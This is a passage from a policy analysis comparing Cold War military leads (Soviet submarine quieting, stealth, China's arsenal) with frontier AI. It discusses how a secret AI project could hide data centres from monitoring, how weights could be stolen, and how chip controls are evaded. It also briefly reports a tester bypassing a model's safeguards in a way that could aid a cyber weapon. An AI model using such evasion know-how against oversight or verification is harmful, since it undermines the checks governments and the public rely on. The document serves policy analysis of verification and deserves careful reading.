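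Sometimes the navy wanted a capability that industry could not supply. The Charlie class carried cruise missiles for use against carriers and needed enough speed to keep up with them. Cote reports that each boat got one reactor instead of two, apparently because reactors were in short supply. The boats could reach only 24 knots, too slow to stay with a carrier group in the open ocean.

Diesel submarines are evidence that the Soviets sometimes chose not to copy. Soviet yards learned to mount the machinery of nuclear submarines on rafts, but during the Cold War they never did so on diesel submarines, which stayed loud whenever they ran their engines. Since the yards already knew how to build rafts, the navy must have thought the benefit too small for the cost. It may have made a similar judgment about its missile submarines, which remained louder than its best attack submarines, because the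 missile submarines could fire from protected waters near home and Soviet leaders had long put land-based missiles first.

### How fast quieting came

The Soviet navy quieted its new submarines as much in about six years, from the Victor III of 1978–79 to the Akula of 1984, as the US Navy had in 15, from Thresher's class to the early Los Angeles class. According to an article published by the Naval Submarine League, it was also quieting some of its older submarines, using techniques that apparently differed from American ones.

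The Soviet Union quieted its submarines very fast for a country that supposedly lacked the ability, but it had help. Machine tools from Japan and Norway probably improved the Akula's propeller, and the Walker spy ring had revealed how easily the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines. The Americans also had to discover which remedies worked, and had less reason to hurry because they were already ahead.

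The strongest evidence that the Soviets were unable to match American quieting comes from the years between 1967 and 1978. Their navy had a mission that required quietness and, if Haas is right about the Victor II, had machinery on rafts by 1972, but it still had no submarine as quiet as Thresher's class. It seems to have been working through Morse's many steps. The strongest evidence that the Soviets had chosen not to match it is how rapidly they progressed once they put quietness ahead of speed, around 1975. On balance, Soviet priorities explain most of the delay before the late 1960s and a good part of it until the mid-1970s. Engineering and manufacturing explain the rest.

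### Stealth

In the 1970s the Soviet Union did not try to build a stealth aircraft. The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984) says its analysts felt "certain" of this. They also judged from Soviet publications that scientists there understood the theory as well as Americans did. Richelson (2013), a historian of intelligence, notes that the Soviet air force neither classified nor used Ufimtsev's work on radar scattering.

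Soviet engineers did work on making things harder for radar to detect. Stepanov's *Antiradar Camouflage*, a Soviet book that the US government had translated, covered how to measure radar cross-sections with scale models and how to reduce them, and described an American test range for such measurements. By 1984, the Soviet Union had been putting radar-absorbing materials on submarines, missile warheads and aircraft for about 20 years, with what the CIA called modest success.

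Coating an existing aircraft is much less effective than designing a new shape. The CIA expected coatings to cut the frontal radar cross-section of some Soviet aircraft by a factor of ten, to about 1 square metre for a bomber. That would shorten a radar's detection range by about 44 percent, whereas the American programme had aimed to shorten it by 90 percent.

The Soviet Union could have afforded an experimental stealth aircraft, since about 50 engineers designed the F-117. A fleet of stealth bombers would have been much more expensive. A Soviet-bloc text on air defence, which the CIA had in translation, put Northrop's contract for designing the American stealth bomber at $7.3 billion.

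The Soviet Union also had less use for such aircraft. It relied mainly on missiles to deliver nuclear weapons to the United States, and by the mid-1970s the United States had dismantled most of the anti-aircraft missiles around its cities. American bombers would have had to cross the densest air defences in the world. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–3–61*, from July 1961, already counted some 1,200 to 1,500 heavy radars and described anti-aircraft missiles as widely deployed.

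The Soviet Union had built most of its air defence system before anyone had a stealth aircraft, and that system was one of the main reasons the United States wanted one. Writers sometimes say that the Soviet Union invested in air defence instead of stealth, but these dates don't fit a deliberate trade of one for the other. The system was expensive, though its exact cost is uncertain. CIA (1987) estimated that a nationwide Soviet missile defence would cost about 50 billion roubles to buy, more than the Soviet Union had spent on buying all its strategic defences, including air defence, over the previous ten years. Its purchases of strategic defences therefore averaged less than 5 billion roubles a year, not counting research or the crews' pay.

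Stealth threatened to make much of this investment useless. The Soviet military's newspaper, Krasnaya Zvezda, complained that the technology might become part of an American policy of "economic attrition", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A country in that position has a strong reason to improve its radars, but not necessarily to build its own stealth aircraft.

### A Soviet attempt that history interrupted

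The CIA thought American interest in stealth had probably led the Soviet Union to intensify its research in the early 1980s. *Soviet 'Stealth' Plane Believed Spotted*, a 1986 wire report in the Los Angeles Times, said satellites had photographed what some analysts took for a prototype stealth fighter. Nobody has confirmed the report, and no such aircraft entered service. The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* cites a 1988 CIA memo that said the Soviets had begun a stealth development programme. The article adds that the Soviet collapse three years later stalled the work.

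These American assessments deserve some caution because the analysts who wrote them often had little access to their own country's stealth programmes. Richelson found that a Top Secret 1985 estimate of Soviet reactions to stealth included a badly inaccurate drawing copied from the magazine Aviation Week. Analysts who did not know what a stealth aircraft looked like could have missed signs of a Soviet one.

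The best reason to doubt that the Soviet Union would have succeeded with more time is that it was far behind in computing, which stealth depends on. China's experience is another reason. China clearly wanted stealth fighters and had money, stolen data and much better computers than the Soviet Union ever had, but the J-20 still took about two decades to develop.

Russia's delay in building stealth aircraft after 1991 is easier to explain, because money was short, as it was for Russian submarines. Russia has since built one, the Su-57, but has not shown that it can afford many.

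The Soviet Union chose not to pursue stealth in the 1970s and probably could not have fielded it quickly if it had tried. Its effort in the 1980s doesn't show whether it could have succeeded, because the country collapsed before the work was finished. Russia's main obstacle was money, and China's was the difficulty of the work.

### China's small arsenal

The Soviet Union clearly tried to match American nuclear weapons, conducting hundreds of tests and building tens of thousands of warheads. It is harder to tell whether China tried, because for half a century it kept a small arsenal and tested rarely.

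China's leaders said after their first test in 1964 that they would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. A force meant only for retaliation can be small, as long as some of it survives an attack. In 1999 only about 20 Chinese warheads could reach the United States. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China's whole stockpile was in the low 200s.

China arguably had little choice for much of this time. It was poor, its industry was backward, and it probably had no light thermonuclear warhead until the test of December 1984. Each nuclear test used scarce plutonium or uranium and the time of a small group of specialists. China was also slow to develop mobile missiles that it could launch quickly.

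But China's record since the 1980s better fits a choice not to copy. By the CIA's estimate, China could have put several warheads on one missile about 35 years before American officials first reported that it had. In 2021, researchers studying satellite images found about 300 new missile silos under construction, and by mid-2024 the Pentagon counted more than 600 warheads. China had added perhaps 100 warheads a year since 2020, up from an average of about four a year before that, without any openly acknowledged nuclear test.

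Analysts disagree about why China began to expand its missile force. One possible reason is that its old force, once seemingly large enough, came to look too small as American sensors, precision weapons and missile defences improved. An attack that destroys 90 percent of 20 missiles leaves two, which American defences might stop, while one that destroys 90 percent of 300 leaves 30.

China's expansion of its arsenal shows that it could build more warheads, and that the arsenal's earlier size was mostly a choice. It reveals little about whether those warheads are as light or as efficient as American ones. China could have tested more often before its moratorium began, so the gap in test data also began partly as a choice, but it now limits China's warhead design and is very hard to close.

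### Time spent waiting and time spent trying

The time a rival takes to catch up includes the years before it makes a serious effort and the years that effort takes. The Soviet Union took about 17 years to build submarines as quiet as Thresher's class. If its serious effort began in 1975, when its navy cancelled its fast new submarine, about 14 years passed before the effort started and the work took only three or four. If the effort began around 1970, as the rafts on the Victor II suggest, the two periods were about equal.

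By contrast, China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service 33 years after the F-117. If it took about 20 years to develop, China waited about 13 years before starting. The American lead in stealth therefore depended much more on the difficulty of the work.

A lead that lasts only because a rival isn't interested in copying it ends once the rival changes its mind and has had time to do the work. How long the rival has already waited is a poor guide to how much longer the lead will last. Soviet submarines were still clearly louder than American ones in 1974, 13 years after Thresher, but the quieter Victor III appeared about four years later. A forecaster in 1974 who projected the record forward might have expected the American advantage to last for decades.

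The leading country can also prompt the change itself, as the United States may have done by talking about stealth in public from 1980.

Cote concludes from Morse's testimony that if the Americans stopped trying to detect their own submarines and then make them quieter, the Soviets would soon catch up. Watching for changes in the rival's priorities also matters. These changes can appear in its budgets and purchases before they affect its weapons. A Soviet trade organisation's search for propeller-milling machines in 1979 was a better warning of the Akula than the noise of any Soviet submarine then at sea.

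## Whether frontier AI could be developed in secret

Unless a state hides its purchases and budgets, rivals can watch them for signs of what it will deploy next. If a state could build frontier AI in secret, its rivals would have no reason to hurry, and its lead might last until they found out.

A frontier AI project would be secret if outsiders didn't know it existed, as with the F-117 before 1988. A well-known company can also have a secret capability, meaning something its model can do that the company has not disclosed. Or it may sell the results openly and keep only its method secret. AI companies routinely keep methods secret, and they have secret capabilities whenever they test a model they have not yet released. No secret frontier project has come to light, either because none exists or because any that does is well hidden.

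The claim that a state could run such a project depends on four premises:

- The state can hide the chips, buildings and power supply.
- Its staff will keep quiet, and its computers will keep thieves out.
- A closed team can keep pace without taking part in open research.
- The state can use the result without revealing it.

### A secret that lasted for months

A case from late 2026 gives some evidence of how long a known company can keep a capability secret. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and told the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing such progress privately since the summer, and that Google had made some too. The companies had not broken the encryption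 but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 2 December the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The companies would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

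Reporters soon learned more than the official statements disclosed. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei thinks it is unclear whether all three did, and the joint statement does not mention a pause. According to Reuters, the NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

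The companies and the government kept the capability secret from the public for up to about six months. Outsiders cannot tell whether foreign intelligence services learned of it sooner. The method is still secret, but the companies never had to hide their existence or their data centres.

### Hiding the data centres

Epoch AI, a research group, maps large AI data centres using satellite images, permits and other public sources. The 99 sites on its list have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

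Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment that large sites place on roofs or beside buildings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the size of a data centre in Inner Mongolia using such images, a model of how much power the cooling equipment can support, and what is known about Huawei's chips. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check because permits and company statements are not reliable enough on their own.

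The table measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The figure for the hypothetical site's power comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and the other figures are from Epoch.

| Site | Power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 100% |
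| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 69% |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 | 81,000 | 5% |
| Hypothetical site with 100,000 H100s | About 130 | 100,000 | 7% |

Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt as the Huawei site. A country with less efficient chips therefore has to hide a larger power supply for the same amount of computing.

But a secret project has no customers to serve and might need far less computing power than Colossus 2 has. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Putting it underwater would be feasible only under conditions that are hard to meet, mainly because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. According to the paper, underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings would be easier.

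Electricity use alone may not reveal a small site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of detection methods, notes that an electricity company would see a steady 10-megawatt load, but that paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals can look much the same. A load of 130 megawatts has fewer innocent explanations. A state could also generate its own power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, but that training spread over many small sites would be harder to spot.

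Inspectors could also question suppliers, because a data centre needs many specialized components besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends this along with site inspections and satellite images, but says such methods would probably work poorly against a well-hidden site with strong security.

Public maps are also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that its map covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing in September 2026. Most of the rest is probably in places Epoch has not yet studied rather than in hidden ones. Still, an extra 130-megawatt site would add less than 1 percent to the power Epoch has mapped, too little to show up as a discrepancy in the total. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, but how much they have found is not public.

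A hidden site would have to keep growing to keep up with the largest data centres. Epoch found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a site that has a fifteenth of the record capacity today and doesn't expand will have less than a two-hundredth of the record in 28 months. Better algorithms might let the project do more with its chips, but they would help its rivals too. Each expansion would bring more deliveries and construction that someone could notice.

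The purpose of a data centre would be easier to hide than the building. Tens of thousands of people worked at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, and few knew what the plants were for. A secret AI training run would be even easier to disguise, because from the outside it looks much like a commercial one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe similarly argue that nuclear technology has its own observable infrastructure, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical.

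The first premise is therefore weak for a hidden complex as large as the biggest known sites, but much stronger for a moderate-sized site or for secret work inside a publicly known data centre.

### Keeping people quiet

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Security officers told most of them only what their own jobs required, and the project stayed secret from the American public for three years, until the United States dropped the bomb. But the army investigated more than 1,500 cases of people passing on project information without permission, and at least three spies at Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs, gave secrets to the Soviet Union, the main American rival after the war.

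The first stealth programme was much smaller, with only about 50 design engineers, though many more people built, maintained and flew the F-117. If each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5 percent with 50 people, 63 percent with 1,000 and more than 99 percent with 5,000. Real people differ in what they know and how tempted they are to talk, but the calculation shows why a small team can keep a secret more easily.

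Leading AI companies employ thousands of people, but far fewer need to understand the most valuable methods. If AI models take over more of the research, a project could need even fewer people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that secret AI research is harder to detect than past covert weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few chips. It therefore recommends monitoring people and money. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring or chip rentals and interview researchers and people close to them, and whistleblowers could report through secure, anonymous channels.

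Hiring can reveal a secret project even if nobody talks. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred that the United States had a bomb project because articles on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. A rival might similarly infer a secret AI project if well-known researchers stopped publishing and left their jobs without saying where they were going.

People at several companies and in government kept the cryptography secret for months, which suggests that such groups can be discreet. The way it ended suggests that discretion becomes hard once secrecy burdens the people keeping it. The first press report of a pause, about OpenAI, appeared on 30 November, two days before the official announcement. By 7 December Reuters had reported the pause at Google and the rules the NSA was considering. Its sources described frustration among researchers and cryptographers at having to stop work when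 encryption most needed attention.

### Protecting the weights

A secret project also has to protect its model weights, since anyone who stole them could run the model and might reveal that it exists.

The size of a model's file gives its owner some protection against theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 22 hours. If the owner limited all outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, the same theft would take about 93 days. A company that serves millions of customers cannot set so low a limit on its whole system, because it has to send them answers. A secret project with a few hundred users could set a limit much closer to that. But no limit on traffic stops an employee from carrying out a disk, and hackers have already copied several terabytes of F-35 data.

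Each person given a copy of a model's weights adds to the risk of a leak. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

A method can be much smaller than a model's weights. For example, a description of a mathematical weakness in an encryption system might fit on a few pages or in one person's memory. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' cryptography work and use it to break encryption, and that the companies are responsible for their own security. A government site might be safer, although the Soviet Union got its bomb design from one.

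Stealing a model's weights does not necessarily end a lead. The thief gets a model that will soon be out of date and still has to learn how to train the next one. Reuters quotes a source as saying that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, stealing the latest American model would save China about three months, or more if the model itself sped up Chinese research.

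### Keeping pace without open research

AI companies already publish much less than they used to. In 2020 OpenAI disclosed the size of its model GPT-3 and described its training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI remained among the leaders, so a company can evidently stay at the frontier while keeping its main methods secret.

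That is only partial evidence that a secret project could do the same. OpenAI's staff could still read other people's papers, hire from competitors and learn from millions of users. A secret project could read the same papers without publishing any. But it would have more trouble recruiting, and its staff could not ask outside specialists about their unpublished work. If most other laboratories also stopped publishing, the project would have less to read.

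The proposed NSA rules show the harm that closing a field might do. American AI companies employ specialists from all over the world. If the rules required security clearances, the companies would have to seek exemptions for these employees or reserve key research for American staff. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access even to their own work.

The pause also set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one source. If Chinese researchers were 90 days behind in cryptography as well and kept working, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead there. But the pause did not stop Anthropic's other research, and a secret project would presumably let cleared staff carry on.

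The discoveries themselves are unlikely to stay secret for long. Two companies made them separately within a short time, so another laboratory with a comparable model might well do the same. Foreign laboratories also learned from the December announcements that there was something to find, much as other governments learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not.

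Soghoian's point is strongest for a single result that others can find on their own. A frontier model also requires a great many chips and years of accumulated engineering, which a rival cannot obtain just by knowing that someone else has succeeded. The United States tried and failed to control the use and export of advanced encryption programs in the 1990s, but unlike frontier models, those programs could be written and run by anyone with an ordinary computer.

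### Using the result without revealing it

Some uses of a secret model would leave little trace. An intelligence agency could use one to read intercepted messages, as long as it did not act on them in ways that revealed the source. The US Navy faced the same limit when it used only passive sonar to follow Soviet submarines. A state could also use a secret model to design weapons or plan research, and rivals would see the results only years later.

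Outsiders may not learn what a model can do even after its release. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI and International Security* that a model can often solve a problem after long reasoning that it can't solve after short reasoning. A state or company with a great deal of computing power could therefore use a public model to get results that ordinary customers never see. The owner may not know the model's limits either. When the AI companies said they could plausibly break some encryption with enough computing power, they were predicting something they had not done.

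Defensive uses are much harder to keep secret. Fixing the encryption weaknesses means moving to newer systems that rest on different mathematics and were originally designed to withstand quantum computers. Banks, phone companies and government offices will not replace their encryption without being told why. After the announcement, Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their own moves to the newer systems, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. The government could have kept the weaknesses secret to spy on others, but American systems would have stayed exposed to anyone else who found them.

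A secret capability cannot deter anyone either, since a rival has to know about a threat to fear it. It may be worse if the rival suspects a capability but can't confirm it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long period when states are unsure what their rivals' AI can do. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel it must strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. That belief could start a war even if it were false. Karl Mueller lists hiding AI facilities among the ways to make such an attack look unlikely to succeed. Secrecy could therefore protect the facilities while making the rival more anxious about them.

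### Proposals for a state-run project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can). The recommendation was mainly about money and contracts for AI companies. A state-run project of that kind need not be secret, since the moon landings were a government project and were televised.

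*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028 and move it to secure sites. The case for a government takeover is that even a small lead could be decisive if AI progresses fast enough, and that companies cannot protect their weights and methods from foreign intelligence services.

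*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI. As Pruet and colleagues summarize its argument, states would find two things unacceptable: a rival's bid for sole dominance and the risk that the rival might lose control of its AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect threatened states to turn to sabotage. If China expected to lose everything, it would have a strong reason to disrupt the project, and a complex large enough to matter would be easy to find.

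Secrecy would also weaken outside scrutiny of safety. Brundage argues that competition already pushes AI companies to cut corners. A secret project would face the same pressure, but journalists, academics and independent testers could not examine its models. Suppose each independent team has a 20 percent chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw. Two teams would have a 36 percent chance of finding it, and 20 teams almost 99 percent. Real teams tend to overlook the same things, so adding teams helps less than these figures suggest, but a project that admits only a few testers would still be more likely to miss the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the same principle in cryptography, where people trust systems that have survived repeated attempts to break them.

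Defenders of government control can reply that outside scrutiny is already limited, because companies decide what to show outsiders. They can also argue that some dangerous findings, such as a way to break encryption, should not go to every academic who asks. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the top models thoroughly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in December 2026 that the government was right to decide who sees what in code-breaking research, but called encryption "a little bit of special case".

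The NSA's present role has some of the same drawbacks as a secret project. VandeHei, who approves of the agency's handling of the encryption findings, reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Outsiders can't check whether the government stopped a safe model or let a dangerous one through. Testers with security clearances who report to Congress instead of the agency could check some of these decisions without publishing their findings.

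## Buyers, suppliers and know-how in AI

The US government can hold back an AI model even though it is far from being its developer's main customer. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. AI accounts for barely 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget, or roughly $10 billion a year, according to an estimate from late 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of as much as $740 billion in total for 2026, based on Fortune's figures. That is more than 70 times the Pentagon's AI spending, although not all of it is for AI.

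Frontier AI has no single buyer, so a Chinese company can recover its development costs from ordinary customers just as an American one can. The Pentagon had cut Anthropic off as a supplier by June 2026, yet the company's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. By contrast, a submarine yard that lost the navy as a customer would probably close.

### Control without buying

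On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The models were available again on 1 July.

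The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the tester had exposed only a few minor software weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, and it is far from clear that this counts as an export.

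The Commerce Department had not previously treated cloud computing as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the department control remote access, according to Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the June order's use of export law unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order or was required to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

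Anthropic obeyed this export ban the same day, although companies with many foreign customers have good reason to fight such bans. OpenAI also gave way to pressure from the administration, confirming on 26 June that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). An executive order earlier that month had said the United States was not creating a licensing regime for AI models, but Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) argues that the administration went on to create one.

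The government can therefore decide who gets the product, as a single buyer could, without having to buy it. That power does less to preserve an American lead in AI than it did with the F-22, because a country that could not buy an F-22 had no equivalent, while a company that loses access to an American model can use a Chinese one that is a few months behind. A ban also takes away revenue that would help pay for the next model. It can shut foreign researchers out of their own company's work too, which Rozenshtein thinks would make it hard for American companies to keep the foreign talent they depend on.

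### Chips and the machines that make them

The supply of advanced chips is the closest match in AI to the specialized industry behind American weapons. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, but Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. The most advanced factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

A lithography machine uses light to project the pattern of a circuit onto silicon. The finest detail it can print in one pass is roughly

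d = kλ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the manufacturing process and is about 0.3 in practice. The older deep ultraviolet machines have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and with an NA of 0.33 the result is 12 nanometres.

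A factory with only the older machines can still make finer details by printing a layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. But every pass takes time and can spoil some chips. Suppose ten layers need very fine detail and each pass ruins 1 percent of the chips. Then 90 percent of the chips survive with one pass per layer, but only 67 percent survive with four. China has made progress this way, according to Scharre (2026), a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington. Scharre also reports that the first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands hard to keep the newer machines out of China.

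The United States does not own most of this industry, so it needs allies to refuse sales too. In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg showed how a company in an allied country can undo such a policy. Lithography is easier to control than propeller milling was, because only one company makes the newest machines. It is also harder to replicate than any single shipyard, because a rival would have to reproduce the work of specialist suppliers in several countries.

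But chips, unlike nuclear submarines, have a commercial market, and their makers want to sell to China. In December 2025 the White House agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. At the time, 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters of AI chips mainly used chips of that generation, according to Dotterrer's article for the Modern War Institute. Scharre writes that none of these H200s had reached China by April 2026, although the Commerce Department had issued some licences and Nvidia had orders.

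### The controls in late 2026 and how buyers evade them

American export controls on advanced chips date from October 2022. For years, though, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. The Commerce Department announced a rule to close this gap in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI).

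The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It controls the chips themselves, which avoids the question of whether cloud computing is an export. Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance, added up across linked data centres. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The largest known data centre has the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s.

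Data centres that already served Chinese companies above that limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American, because officials fear that chips sent there will end up in China. It formally abolished an export-control category that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 for the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration had never enforced it.

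Recent cases show why officials worry about the route through Southeast Asia:

- The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, over possible violations of export controls. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).
- A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) recounts.
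- Prosecutors have charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.
- Chinese universities on an American blacklist obtained Nvidia chips, according to records described by Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

If each of the 917 servers held eight chips, as many AI servers do, there would be about 7,300 chips. That is plenty for a university or for testing new methods, but if they were H100s, it would be only about half a percent of the largest data centre's capacity. Nobody knows how many similar shipments go undetected. Smuggling seems better suited to keeping Chinese research going than to matching American computing power. Renting chips abroad could supply much more. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that the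 Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas chips.

The supplier condition therefore holds in part. It limits China's computing power but has not stopped Chinese companies from building models close to the frontier.

### How AI know-how spreads

Training a frontier model takes judgment that companies rarely publish. Engineers have to decide which data to include, recognise when a training run is going wrong, and guess which small experiments will predict the result of a large one. This judgment resembles that of warhead designers, and if it were as hard to acquire, newcomers would need many years to learn it.

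The Chinese company DeepSeek is evidence that a foreign company can build strong AI without hiring its experts from American laboratories. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. It built R1 with techniques that began in Western research. Nearly all of the roughly 200 people credited on R1 had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had never studied anywhere else.

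One reason may be that AI engineers can practise far more often than bomb designers could. The United States averaged about 22 nuclear tests a year, whereas an AI laboratory with enough chips can train thousands of small models a year. Chip controls may therefore slow the growth of know-how as well as limit the size of the final model.

Skill also spreads when researchers change jobs, but fewer are moving between countries. According to figures cited in the Modern War Institute article, American institutions employed 59 percent of top AI researchers in 2019 but only 42 percent in 2022, while China's share more than doubled, to 28 percent. The drop in moves between countries over the same period suggests that China kept more of the researchers it trained. The balance may have changed since 2022.

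Anyone can read published research. Researchers posted about 12,500 AI papers on the main preprint server in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025. Better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. If a model takes 90,000 chips to train today, a similar one would take about 30,000 in a year and 10,000 in two years, with the same training time. A rival short of chips can therefore match today's best models later, though by then the leader will have better ones.

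Companies that release open-weight models give others the finished product. An October 2025 estimate put the best of these models about three months behind the frontier. After the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, outside programmers produced improved versions within weeks. A Google engineer wrote in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" against competitors.

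Rivals can also learn from a model without seeing its weights. In a technique called distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers and trains another model to imitate them. Scharre says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all caught foreign competitors doing this on a large scale, in violation of the companies' terms of service. He thinks distillation cancels out the American advantage in the most advanced capabilities.

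That claim is a little too strong. A developer cannot distil a model until it can use it, so a company that relies on distillation tends to stay behind, as Soviet engineers did when they copied Western microprocessors. The copier also gains much of what the finished model can do but does not learn how to train the next one. An American company can slow distillation by releasing its best model to only a few customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

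Some know-how is harder to copy because it is held by the people who use a model. Dotterrer argues that adapting a general model to a military problem takes people who understand both the software and the operation. The US Army trains officers for this work, but he reports that they do worse in promotion than the army as a whole. A rival that downloads an open-weight model does not get these people, but it can train its own. Unwritten skill therefore protects AI companies somewhat, but much less than it protected the builders of jet engines.

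### A rival that is already competing

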